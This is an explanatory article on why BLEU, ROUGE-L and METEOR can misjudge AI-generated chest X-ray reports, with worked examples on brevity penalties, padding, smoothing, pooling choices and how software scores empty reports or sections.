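# Why BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR can mislead when judging AI-generated radiology reports: brevity penalties and empty sections

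## What do BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR measure in a radiology report?

After reading a chest X-ray, a radiologist writes a short report on what the image shows and what it probably means. Research on radiology report generation aims to have software write this report from the image. *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (Guo, Tahir and colleagues, 2024) reviews 112 papers from the field and attributes demand for such software to a shortage of radiologists. In 2015, for example, about 330,000 patients in the UK waited more than 30 days for a report.

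Most of these systems have an encoder, which turns the image into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the report from those numbers one word at a time (Liu, Tian and Song, 2023, *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning-based Research on Radiology Report Generation*). Newer systems use a large language model as the decoder, including several that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) work with in *CCS*. During training, the system receives images paired with radiologists' reports and is adjusted to give a higher probability to each next word the radiologist wrote. This teaches it a good deal about phrasing, whether or not it also learns to detect disease.

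Researchers test a report-writing system on images that were not used to train it. The test portion of MIMIC-CXR, one of the two most popular public collections of chest X-rays and reports, has 2,347 studies with a description of the image, according to *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package for scoring radiology text. Radiologists cannot read that many drafts each time a team changes a setting, so a program compares each draft (the candidate) with the radiologist's own text for the same image (the reference). For years the usual measures have been BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which researchers borrowed from machine translation and text summarisation. All three are based on the words that the two texts share. They can mislead mainly because a count of shared words depends on the length of the texts as well as their medical content.

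### What a chest X-ray report contains

A radiology report has two main sections. The findings section lists what the radiologist observed, region by region, and the impression gives the conclusion. In a sample report that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the findings list a normal-sized heart, surgical clips, no pneumothorax (air between the lung and chest wall), a small left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and an abnormal contour in the middle of the chest. The impression mentions only the effusion and the swollen lymph nodes that explain the contour.

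Report generators normally write only the findings section. Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) explain in *SemEnrich* that the impression often draws on the patient's history and the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, which the image does not show. Many public reports also lack either the findings or the impression, so the choice of reference text matters.

Most sentences in the findings describe something normal. In the example report that Gulluk and Gevaert print, six of seven sentences describe healthy anatomy or an absent disease, and the other describes calcification in the wall of the aorta. Jing, Wang and Xing (2020), in *Show, Describe and Conclude*, put the usual ratio at 4 to 12 normal sentences for each abnormal one. Radiologists write "no pneumothorax" to let the referring doctor know that somebody looked for one.

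Healthy chests look much alike, so the wording for them varies little, and many radiologists use a normal template, which is stock text that fits any healthy patient. The template in *Replace and Report* (2023) has 23 sentences of findings, nearly all of them stock negatives such as "No fibrosis", which appears twice. In one training set described in *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020), a single normal report occurs 60,935 times, and the same text without its opening line on clinical data occurs another 56,114 times.

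Gulluk and Gevaert also say that clinicians often leave out normal observations because they consider them uninformative. Normal sentences still outnumber abnormal ones in what radiologists write, but the number of negative findings in a given reference depends partly on the habits of whoever wrote it. Report length also varies widely. *Automatic structuring of radiology reports with on-premise open-source large language models* gives a median of 61 words and three pathological findings for 202 reports from MIMIC-CXR, which range from 21 to 182 words.

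### The three formulas

Precision is the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference, so adding unsupported words lowers it. Recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate, so leaving things out lowers it.

**BLEU** came first. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published it in 2002 as a cheap way to score machine translations against human ones. It uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words: "pleural effusion" is a 2-gram. For each n, the program computes a precision:

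p_n = matched n-grams in the candidate ÷ all n-grams in the candidate

BLEU clips its matches, counting an n-gram at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the candidate "no no no no" would have a unigram precision of 1 instead of 1/4 against any reference with a single "no".

Precision has an obvious loophole, since a candidate of one safe word can score 1. BLEU closes it with the brevity penalty, BP. Write c for the length of the candidate and r for the length of the reference:

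BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU-N = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BLEU-1 uses single words only, and BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU as a corpus-level score, which pools the word counts of all the texts in a test set before dividing. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) point out in *METEOR* that BLEU can be meaningless for a single sentence.

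Banerjee and Lavie also explain why BLEU leaves recall out. Its designers expected several reference translations for each sentence, and it is unclear how to define recall against several texts at once. This reason mostly doesn't apply in radiology, where a study usually has one report by one radiologist. A single report also lacks the alternative phrasings, if only some of those possible, that four reference translations would provide.

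**ROUGE-L** is from a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for judging automatic summaries. The L refers to the longest common subsequence, or LCS, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length gives a precision and a recall:

P = LCS ÷ c, and R = LCS ÷ r

F = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (R + β² × P)

The constant β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. With β = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary F1, 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is used below.

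**METEOR** is Banerjee and Lavie's own answer to the missing recall in BLEU. The program first pairs off words between the two texts, each word with at most one partner. By default it looks for identical words, then for words with the same stem, then for synonyms. If several pairings match equally many words, it takes the one in which the fewest links cross. With m matched words, P = m ÷ c and R = m ÷ r as before, and the two combine with most of the weight on recall:

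Fmean = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

A second factor deals with word order. The program groups the matched words into the fewest possible chunks, where a chunk is a run of words that stand next to each other, in the same order, in both texts. Then:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ m)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

METEOR's heavy weight on recall is based on translation data. Banerjee and Lavie scored seven Chinese-to-English systems and compared the scores with human ratings of adequacy and fluency. Across systems, the correlation with the ratings was 0.964 for METEOR, 0.941 for recall alone, 0.817 for BLEU and 0.752 for precision alone. Seven systems is a small sample, and for individual Chinese-to-English sentences METEOR's correlation was only 0.331. Banerjee and Lavie noted that they had not yet optimized the penalty's constants. Later versions of the METEOR software use different constants, so a current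 program will not exactly reproduce the hand calculation below.

### One effusion, two candidates

Suppose the radiologist wrote the following, with punctuation removed:

- **Reference** (14 words): there is a small right pleural effusion no pneumothorax the heart size is normal
- **Candidate A** (12 words): there is no pleural effusion no pneumothorax the heart size is normal
- **Candidate B** (4 words): small right pleural effusion

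A denies the one abnormality in the image. B states it correctly, with its size and side, and omits two useful negatives.

Every word in A occurs in the reference, but A contains "no" twice and the reference contains it once. Clipping counts only one "no", so 11 of A's 12 words match. The longest common subsequence is also 11 words long, consisting of "there is" and everything from "pleural effusion" to the end. METEOR counts these two stretches as two chunks. All four words of B match, in one chunk.

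| Step | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched words, m | 11 | 4 |
| Precision, m ÷ c | 11/12 = 0.917 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Recall, m ÷ r | 11/14 = 0.786 | 4/14 = 0.286 |
| Brevity penalty, exp(1 − r/c) | exp(1 − 14/12) = 0.846 | exp(1 − 14/4) = 0.082 |
| **BLEU-1** | 0.917 × 0.846 = **0.78** | 1 × 0.082 = **0.08** |
| Longest common subsequence | 11 | 4 |
| **ROUGE-L F1** | 2 × 0.917 × 0.786 ÷ 1.703 = **0.85** | 2 × 1 × 0.286 ÷ 1.286 = **0.44** |
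| Fmean | 7.20 ÷ 9.04 = 0.797 | 2.86 ÷ 9.29 = 0.308 |
| Fragmentation penalty | 0.5 × (2/11)³ = 0.003 | 0.5 × (1/4)³ = 0.008 |
| **METEOR** | 0.797 × 0.997 = **0.79** | 0.308 × 0.992 = **0.31** |

A scores higher than B on all three metrics, and its BLEU-1 is nearly ten times B's. B's BLEU-4 is 0.08, the same as its BLEU-1, against 0.65 for A. All of B's n-grams, up to its single 4-gram, occur in the reference, so its precision is perfect at every n and its low BLEU scores are due entirely to the brevity penalty. Without the penalty, B would have the higher BLEU-1, at 1.00 to A's 0.92.

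B deserves to lose some points, because a doctor who wanted to rule out a pneumothorax could not do so from it. But two missing negatives should not put B far below a report that would lead a doctor to send a patient home with an undetected effusion.

Seven of A's 11 matching words come from "no pneumothorax" and "the heart size is normal", which would be true of most patients. Two more are "there is". The last two are "pleural effusion", which match even though A denies that there is one. The denial lowers A's scores only through one extra "no" and three missing reference words, "a", "small" and "right", which the formulas weight equally.

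Small changes to the reference text also show that these metrics do not measure meaning. Replacing "right" with "left" puts the fluid on the wrong side, yet the altered text scores 0.93 on all three. Reversing the order of the three statements without changing their wording, so that the heart comes first and the effusion last, makes no clinical difference. As Gulluk and Gevaert observe, a radiologist can list findings in any order. After this reordering, BLEU-1 stays at 1 and METEOR falls to 0.94, but ROUGE-L drops to 0.50 because only the seven words about the effusion still form a common subsequence. ROUGE-L therefore scores a harmless reordering far lower than an effusion on the wrong side.

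Paraphrase is also a problem. "Mild cardiomegaly" and "the heart is slightly enlarged" mean the same thing but share no words. METEOR's synonym step matches only single words, so it can't match a term in one text to a phrase in the other. Xu and colleagues list insensitivity to paraphrase and to clinical correctness as the main reasons such scores perform poorly on radiology reports.

The handling of punctuation also affects the score. Some software counts each full stop as a word, which raises A's BLEU-1 from 0.78 to 0.82 with no change to the report. *TALON* (2026), which describes a generator that uses a patient's earlier X-rays, treats BLEU differences between papers as only descriptive, because the scores can depend on how each team normalised its text and split it into words. Averaging methods also differ. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) computes BLEU and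 METEOR over the whole corpus but averages ROUGE-L over individual reports.

### Why the scores are still in use

Despite these problems, researchers still use the three scores. The review by Liu and colleagues lists 45 report generators, each with an entry for "NLG metrics", the field's term for general text scores. *Efficient Multi-Granularity Knowledge Transfer for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes the three as widely used to assess the fluency and accuracy of generated reports, though the worked example gives little reason to trust them on accuracy. The main MIMIC-CXR table in *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (November 2026) has columns for BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L. In *SliceWorld*, Tian and Song (2026) also use the scores for reports on CT scans.

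These scores remain in use largely because they are convenient. They need no medical annotation or trained model, as Xu and colleagues note, and researchers can compare their results with those in older papers. Many papers now also report clinical metrics, which are automatic scores that compare the medical findings stated in two reports. *TALON* treats the clinical metrics as primary. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) uses only clinical metrics in its main comparison, though one of them, RadCliQ, is a composite score that takes BLEU-2 as an input.

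Jing and colleagues worked around the large number of normal sentences in reports by training their system with a BLEU-4 reward computed separately for normal and abnormal sentences. Published scores are rarely split this way, so one number covers both the stock negative statements and the abnormal findings.

Differences in BLEU between systems are often small. On CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans, the smallest version of Tian and Song's system reaches a BLEU-4 of 22.2 on a scale of 100, against 21.7 for the best earlier system in their table. If the n-gram precisions stayed constant, raising the length ratio c/r from 0.90 to 0.92 would produce the same gain through the brevity penalty. Tian and Song's clinical metrics also improve, so length may not explain their gain, but BLEU scores alone are not enough to tell.

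## How does a report that is too short or too long change each score?

The length of a candidate report affects all three scores, but by very different amounts. To isolate the effect, take a reference of r words and two candidates with no medical errors. The truncated report copies the reference word for word but stops early. The padded report copies the whole reference, then adds text that matches nothing in it, such as true remarks about the ribs that the radiologist left out.

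Let x be the length ratio c/r. Every word of the truncated report matches, so its precision is 1 and its recall is x. The padded report has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/x. Putting these values into the formulas of the previous section gives each score as a function of length alone:

| Score | Truncated report (x below 1) | Padded report (x above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | exp(1 − 1/x) | 1/x |
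| ROUGE-L, F1 | 2x ÷ (x + 1) | 2 ÷ (x + 1) |
| METEOR | 10x ÷ (x + 9) | 10 ÷ (x + 9) |

The METEOR row leaves out the penalty for fragmented word order, which is about 0.00003 for an unbroken run of 25 words. BLEU-4 equals BLEU-1 for the truncated report because all its n-grams match. For the padded report, BLEU-4 is slightly lower than BLEU-1.

The next table has the resulting numbers. Its fourth column uses a version of ROUGE-L that gives more weight to recall and is the default in many packages.

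| Length ratio x | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L, F1 | ROUGE-L, β = 1.2 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

ROUGE-L F1 is symmetric. Half the reference scores 0.67, and so does the whole reference with as much unrelated text again.

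METEOR penalises missing text more than extra text. A report that omits the last quarter of the reference scores 0.77, and so does one that reproduces the whole reference but adds three unrelated words for every word of it. A doctor would find the second report nearly unusable.

BLEU does the opposite and penalizes short reports more than long ones, though only when the difference in length is large. A report that is 1% too short or 1% too long loses about 1% of its score. At larger differences, the exponential brevity penalty lowers the scores of short reports much faster. A report four times as long as the reference keeps a quarter of its score, while one a quarter as long keeps about a twentieth. Papineni (2002) explained that BLEU has no separate penalty for long candidates because extra words already lower the precision, and a second penalty would count the same fault twice.

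### When an extra word raises the score

Real candidates match only part of the reference. Let m be the number of matched words (for ROUGE-L, the length of the longest common subsequence). Substituting P = m/c and R = m/r and simplifying gives:

BLEU-1 = (m ÷ c) × BP

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × m ÷ (c + β²r)

METEOR's Fmean = 10m ÷ (c + 9r)

In this form, METEOR's Fmean is the ROUGE-L formula with β = 3, except that the two metrics count matches differently. When the candidate and the reference are the same length, the candidate's length makes up a tenth of the denominator in Fmean and half of it in ROUGE-L F1.

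If a report scores 0.30 on a given metric, adding a word raises that score on average when the word's chance of matching the reference is above 15% for ROUGE-L F1, 3% for METEOR's Fmean, or 30% for BLEU-1. The BLEU-1 threshold applies only if the report is already at least as long as the reference.

If the candidate is shorter than the reference, any extra word raises BLEU-1, even one that matches nothing. With m fixed, (m ÷ c) × exp(1 − r/c) rises until c reaches r, because the brevity penalty relaxes faster than precision falls. For example, a truncated copy containing 25 words of a 50-word reference has a BLEU-1 of 0.37. Adding 25 words of nonsense raises it to 0.50, but lowers ROUGE-L F1 from 0.67 to 0.50 and METEOR from 0.53 to 0.50. A team that tunes its system on BLEU therefore has a reason to make short reports longer, even if the extra words add no information.

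### A brevity penalty printed upside down

The 2023 review by Liu and colleagues inverts the fraction in BLEU's brevity penalty. For candidates shorter than the reference, it gives the penalty as exp(1 − c/r), where c is the candidate's length and r is the reference's, but the correct form is exp(1 − r/c). The printed version is always greater than 1 for a short report, so it raises the score instead of lowering it. It would multiply a half-length report's precision by 1.65 instead of 0.37, and the multiplier would approach 2.72 as the report's length approached zero.

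For candidates B and A in the effusion example, the printed formula would turn BLEU-1 scores of 0.08 and 0.78 into 2.04 and 1.06.

Anyone who programmed the formula as printed would notice a score above 1, but generated reports rarely have a precision near 1. With a precision of 0.4, a half-length report would score 0.66 instead of the correct 0.15, and 0.66 doesn't look impossible. The misprint probably didn't affect the results that the review lists, since they came from other papers.

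### Which version of ROUGE-L a package computes

Liu and colleagues also write that β in ROUGE-L is "usually set to a large number", which would make the score almost pure recall, so the padded report would score close to 1 at any length. Researchers in this field commonly use software with a much smaller β.

The COCO caption tools, a set of scripts for scoring captions of everyday photographs, include a ROUGE-L script, *rouge.py* by Vedantam (2015), that sets β to 1.2. A comment in the code attributes the value to a "discussion with Hovey", who worked with Lin on ROUGE. The scripts entered radiology with R2Gen, a report generator from 2020 that later papers often use as a baseline. A copy of its code on the Chinese platform OpenI includes a folder of the COCO tools, adapted to Python 3. Audio captioning adopted the same script, and the documentation for aac-metrics' *aac_metrics.functional.rouge_l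 module* also gives 1.2 as the default.

Other packages compute the balanced F1. One is the module in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge*, which its developers adapted from the torchmetrics library.

With β = 1.2, the half-length truncated report scores 0.63 and the double-length padded report scores 0.71, whereas F1 is 0.67 for both. Real differences in length are smaller. With the same matches, a candidate at 80% of the reference's length scores 2% lower with β = 1.2 than with F1, and a candidate at 120% scores just under 2% higher. For a typical ROUGE-L of 0.27, the score shifts by about 0.005 either way.

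This matters because systems' scores are close. *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation* (Tanida, Müller and colleagues, 2023) lists ROUGE-L scores for eight earlier systems, and five of them lie between 0.283 and 0.285. Most of these scores come from the original papers, so if two papers used different values of β, that difference could reverse the order of their systems.

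### One score for the test set, or an average of many

Software can compute one score for a test set by pooling the reports, as in the corpus-level score, or by scoring each report and averaging the results.

Papineni and colleagues described BLEU's pooled precision as an average that weights each sentence by its number of words, and reports are weighted the same way. Reports in the MIMIC-CXR sample mentioned earlier ranged from 21 to 182 words. The longest therefore counts almost nine times as much as the shortest in a pooled score, but the two count equally in an average of per-report scores.

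Pooling also hides length errors. Suppose a test set has two references of 50 words each, and the system produces a truncated report of 25 words for one and a padded report of 75 words for the other. The pooled candidates have 100 words, the same as the references, so the brevity penalty is 1.

| Score | Truncated report (25 words) | Padded report (75 words) | Average of the two | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
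| BLEU-1 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The choice makes little difference to ROUGE-L and METEOR here, but it changes BLEU-1 by almost half. The gap depends on how unevenly the candidates fall short in length. If every candidate in the test set fell short by the same proportion, both methods would give the same brevity penalty.

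Common packages also differ in whether they pool counts across reports or average the reports' scores. In *BLEU Score*, part of the Python language-processing toolkit NLTK, the function for whole test sets pools the counts, and the function for single texts runs the same calculation on one pair. Ignite, a PyTorch library, averages by default and offers pooling as an option. For the two reports above, NLTK's test-set function would therefore give a BLEU-1 of 0.75 and Ignite's default would give 0.52, both under the name BLEU. ROUGE-L is more uniform, since Vedantam's script averages over images and PaddleNLP averages over individual texts.

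As a result, a single table often mixes pooled and averaged scores. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints*, an October 2026 paper that pools BLEU and METEOR and averages ROUGE-L, is unusual mainly in stating this. Its system, RadCarve, has an overall length ratio of 0.98, so the brevity penalty lowers its pooled BLEU by only 2%. That would be true even if half its reports were much too short and the other half much too long. Its ROUGE-L would reflect the unevenness, but only weakly, as the example shows. Mixing pooled and averaged scores therefore makes the columns of such a table differ in their sensitivity to length, independently of the metrics' formulas.

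### Smoothing

Scoring reports one at a time also causes a problem for BLEU-4, which is zero whenever no run of four words matches the reference. This is common for a single report but rare when matches are pooled across a test set, because some report will share a phrase such as "no pleural effusion or" with its reference.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small positive value. According to its documentation, NLTK implements smoothing techniques that Boxing Chen and Colin Cherry compared in 2014. Two of these techniques are easy to work through by hand.

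Suppose a 20-word candidate, as long as its reference, matches 12 of its 20 single words, 5 of 19 pairs, 1 of 18 triples and none of 17 runs of four. Without smoothing, its BLEU-4 is 0. One smoothing technique replaces the zero count with a constant ε, 0.1 by default in NLTK, which makes the last precision 0.1/17 and BLEU-4 0.08. Another adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision except the one for single words, which makes BLEU-4 0.18. Papers seldom mention which setting they used.

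Smoothing with ε also gives short reports an advantage. The substitute precision is ε divided by the number of 4-grams in the candidate, so with ε = 0.1 it is 0.1/7 for a 10-word candidate and 0.1/97 for a 100-word one. After the fourth root, this factor is nearly twice as large for the short candidate. The brevity penalty reduces this advantage only if the candidate is shorter than its reference. A 10-word candidate keeps the full advantage if the radiologist's report is also 10 words long.

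### A generator that described too many regions

Published results from real systems show similar patterns, although length is never the only thing that varies. Tanida and colleagues built a region-by-region report generator. An object detector locates 29 anatomical regions in the chest X-ray, and a classifier selects which ones to describe. A language model writes a sentence or two about each selected region. The program then joins the sentences and removes near-duplicates, keeping the longer of two similar ones.

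The classifier selected too many regions. Its recall was 0.904, so it rarely missed a region that the radiologist had described, but its precision was only 0.594. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of selected regions to described regions, about 1.5. For healthy regions alone, the precision was 0.459 and the ratio about 2, so the generator described roughly twice as many healthy regions as the radiologist did.

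On 32,711 test images, the generator's METEOR was 0.168, higher than the 0.158 of the best earlier system in the comparison. On the same reports, its ROUGE-L was 0.264, lower than that of all eight earlier systems with a ROUGE-L score, which ranged from 0.272 to 0.285.

Tanida and colleagues attributed the low ROUGE-L to the extra regions, which reduce precision. They argued that the extra text did no harm, because the choice of which healthy regions to mention is too arbitrary for any model to learn. In one of their examples, the generated report for a patient with a breathing tube contains four correct negative statements that the radiologist left out. The clinical results partly support their argument. When an automatic labeller checked the generated and original reports for five common findings, the F1 for agreement was 0.547, against 0.447 for the best earlier system not trained directly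 on such a score.

The pattern fits the formulas, since surplus text lowers ROUGE-L much more than METEOR. But the explanation is uncertain. The generated reports averaged only 52 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while Liu and colleagues give an average length of 57.5 words for MIMIC-CXR reports. The two averages cover different selections of reports, but they make it doubtful that the generated reports were longer overall. The generated reports may have had extra topics more than extra words.

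Two other causes could have contributed. One is sentence order, because the program joins sentences region by region and ROUGE-L is sensitive to order. The other is capital letters, because Vedantam's ROUGE-L script treats "Heart" and "heart" as different words unless an earlier step converts the text to lower case. When Tanida and colleagues converted the reference reports to lower case, as they believed some rival teams had done, their BLEU-1 rose from 0.373 to 0.400 and their METEOR did not change. Separate figures for ROUGE-L precision and recall would help to tell these causes apart.

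Another of their experiments produced a clearer difference in length. Without the classifier, the language model had to decide when to write nothing about a region, and the reports averaged 39 tokens. Adding the classifier raised the average to 52 tokens and METEOR from 0.135 to 0.161, a gain of 19%. Tanida and colleagues suggested that the language model learned to write better sentences once it no longer had to decide this. Length alone could also account for the gain. If the longer reports had matched the reference at the same rate per word, the formula for Fmean gives a rise of about 30% for references of 50 to 60 words. The labeller's recall for the five findings also rose, from 0.359 to 0.551, so the added text did contain real findings, but METEOR would have risen even without them.

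### Very long and slightly short reports in a 2026 comparison

*Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* includes a more extreme case in its comparison, a system called CURE that describes each of the 29 regions in turn and then adds a complete report. On a sample of 500 images, CURE's output averaged 41 sentences, against 7 for RadCarve, whose reports are about as long as the radiologists'. If the two systems' sentences are similar in length, CURE's length ratio is near 6. At that ratio, even a report that contained the entire reference word for word could score at most 0.17 on BLEU-1 and 0.29 on ROUGE-L F1, though it could still reach 0.67 on METEOR.

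CURE's actual scores follow these limits. Among the eight entries in the table, it has the lowest BLEU-1 (0.095) and ROUGE-L (0.145), but the third-highest METEOR (0.156). MAIRA-2, a 2024 generator, has about twice CURE's BLEU-1 but a lower METEOR (0.103). Their F1 scores for the same five findings are almost equal, at 0.544 for CURE and 0.551 for MAIRA-2, so neither the large gap in BLEU-1 nor the opposite gap in METEOR reflects much difference in the findings that the labeller detected.

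The same paper also includes reports that were too short. In one experiment, RadCarve described regions one at a time instead of in groups. This produced many repeated sentences, and after the program removed them, the length ratio was 0.80 instead of 0.98. BLEU-1 fell from 0.390 to 0.347 and METEOR from 0.169 to 0.147, while ROUGE-L barely changed, from 0.268 to 0.266.

The brevity penalty at these two ratios is about 0.78 and 0.98. Dividing BLEU-1 by the penalty gives a single-word precision of roughly 0.44 for the shorter reports and 0.40 for the longer ones. The shorter reports were thus slightly more accurate word for word, and scored lower on BLEU-1 only because of the penalty. The lower score was warranted in this case because the missing words included real findings. The labeller's recall over 14 categories fell from 0.507 to 0.393, while its precision hardly changed. ROUGE-L reflected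 almost none of that loss.

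## What score does an empty report or an empty section get?

A generated report can be empty because the generator failed on the image, or because the program that reads its output could not find the text it expected. In *S-RRG-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to write reports in JSON, a data format that other programs can read, and run a repair tool on its output before scoring it. Radiologists also leave blanks, mostly in single sections, such as the catheter section when the patient has no catheter. If a radiologist wrote no findings section, research teams usually drop the study before scoring.

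The formulas for BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR don't fully cover blank text, so software developers have to choose a score, and their choices differ.

### Where the formulas divide by zero

As before, c is the length of the candidate, r the length of the reference and m the number of matched words.

If only the candidate is empty, precision (m ÷ c) becomes 0 ÷ 0 and the brevity penalty contains r ÷ 0. Zero is still the sensible score, because the scores of the truncated report from the previous section approach zero as the report gets shorter. A word-for-word extract one-twentieth as long as the reference has a BLEU-1 of 0.000000006, a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.10 and a METEOR of 0.06.

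If only the reference is empty, recall (m ÷ r) becomes 0 ÷ 0. BLEU is still 0, because it doesn't use recall and its brevity penalty is 1 when the candidate is longer than the reference. ROUGE-L and METEOR are also 0 when written as single fractions, 2m ÷ (c + r) and 10m ÷ (c + 9r).

If both texts are empty, the one-line formulas also become 0 ÷ 0, and taking a limit doesn't give a single answer. A copy of the reference scores 1 on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L at every length down to one word, while two texts with no words in common score 0 at every length. Two empty texts are identical but also have no words in common, so either score would fit.

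METEOR's word-order penalty also becomes 0 ÷ 0 whenever no words match, even if both texts are long, because it divides the number of chunks by m.

### What the software returns

NLTK's BLEU returns 0 when the candidate, the reference or both are empty, and NLTK includes tests for all three cases. *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, by Lee, Li and colleagues, sets the brevity penalty to 0 for an empty candidate and returns 0 whenever no words match. NLTK's METEOR also returns 0 when no words match, which covers the same three cases.

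sacreBLEU's *bleu.py*, from a BLEU package for machine translation, stops early and returns 0 if nothing matches, so it agrees with NLTK on all three.

In the COCO caption tools, the score depends on the metric. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Caption Evaluation*, add 10⁻¹⁵ to every match count and 10⁻⁹ to every denominator to avoid division by zero in BLEU. All three cases then give a BLEU that rounds to 0 at any precision a paper would report.

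Their ROUGE-L script gives two blank texts a score of 1. It splits each text at every space, and Python's command for this turns an empty text into a list containing one empty word. Each blank text therefore has a length of 1, the two empty words match, and precision and recall are both 1. The BLEU script in the same package uses a slightly different form of the command, which returns an empty list, so the two scripts give opposite scores to the same pair of blank texts. Nothing in the code suggests that anyone intended this.

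Other packages have patched the ROUGE-L script or written their own. aac-metrics' *Source code for aac_metrics.functional.rouge_l* adds a line that returns 0 for an empty candidate, so two blank texts score 0. It has no such line for the reference, so if the tokenizer (the function that splits text into words) returns nothing for an empty reference, the program divides by zero and stops. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Summarization*, a tutorial that builds ROUGE-L by hand, returns 0 if either text is empty. So does the n-gram version of ROUGE in OpenMMLab's MMEval.

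| Software | Candidate empty | Reference empty | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU in NLTK | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU in sacreBLEU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU in the COCO tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L in the COCO tools | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| ROUGE-L in aac-metrics | 0 | 0 or an error | 0 |
| ROUGE-L in the Google Cloud tutorial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| METEOR in NLTK | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The COCO tools compute METEOR by passing each pair of texts to a Java program, *Meteor 1.5*. The Python script around it has no rule for blank text, so the score depends on the Java program. Scoring an empty text against a real report, and then against another empty text, is the quickest way to find out what *Meteor 1.5* or Google Research's *rouge-score 0.1.2* returns.

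The COCO scripts check that the candidates and references cover the same images, so they stop with an error if a study is missing from the output file. A study with an empty text passes that check.

### Very short texts

Very short sections cause similar trouble. Suppose the radiologist and the model both write exactly "no pleural effusion". Neither text contains a run of four words, so the last of BLEU-4's four precisions is 0 ÷ 0. These are the scores for this perfect match:

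| Software and setting | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| NLTK, default | 0 |
| sacreBLEU, default | 0 |
| COCO tools | 0.03 |
| NLTK, with ε = 0.1 in place of a zero count | 0.56 |
| NLTK, with 1 added to the counts for longer runs | 0.84 |
| sacreBLEU, with its "effective order" option | 1.00 |

The effective-order option stops the calculation at the longest run of words the candidate can contain. sacreBLEU prints a recommendation to turn it on for single texts but leaves it off by default.

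METEOR's original formula has a milder version of the fault. One matched word forms one chunk, so the penalty is 0.5 × (1 ÷ 1)³, and a one-word section such as "normal" scores only 0.50 even when it matches the reference exactly. An exact two-word match scores 0.94.

### One blank report among ten

Averaging can also hide a blank report. For example, a generator might be tested on ten images, each with a 45-word reference report. It writes nine 50-word reports, each containing all 45 words of its reference in order plus 5 others, and returns nothing for the tenth image.

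For corpus-level BLEU-1, the candidates have 9 × 50 = 450 words, of which 405 match, so the precision is 0.90. The references have 10 × 45 = 450 words. Because the two totals are equal, the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU-1 is 0.90. Deleting the failed study shrinks the references to 405 words, but BLEU-1 is still 0.90. The empty report doesn't lower the score because the 45 surplus words in the nine good reports offset the 45 words it is missing.

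The last column of the table below replaces the blank with a bad report of 50 words, 15 of them matching in order. The METEOR row leaves out the penalty for word order.

| Score | Failed study deleted | Blank report included | Bad report instead of blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1, pooled | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| BLEU-1, average of reports | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ROUGE-L F1, average of reports | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
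| METEOR, pooled | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Every score except pooled BLEU falls by about a tenth when one report in ten is blank. Pooled BLEU is also higher with a blank report than with a bad one, because a blank adds nothing to the denominator of precision. A team that tunes on pooled BLEU would raise its score by having its system leave reports blank for difficult images, as long as the other reports are long enough to make up for the missing words.

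If the non-blank reports have a length ratio of x, the brevity penalty does not lower pooled BLEU until the share of blank reports exceeds 1 − 1/x. In the example, x is 1.11, so up to one report in ten can be blank without a penalty. CURE, the generator from the 2026 comparison with a length ratio near 6, could return nothing for about five images in six without a penalty. If a system's non-blank reports match the references in length, leaving 10% of its reports blank would lower its pooled BLEU by about 10%.

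The COCO tools pool BLEU and average ROUGE-L. Chen and colleagues also changed the METEOR program to pool its counts over the whole test set. A team using these tools on the ten reports would therefore see the failure in ROUGE-L and METEOR but not in BLEU.

### Blank headings inside a report

Some generators write structured reports with fixed headings such as "Pleura" and "Cardiovascular", and researchers score each section separately and average the results. Blank sections are common in these reports because radiologists rarely have something to write under every heading.

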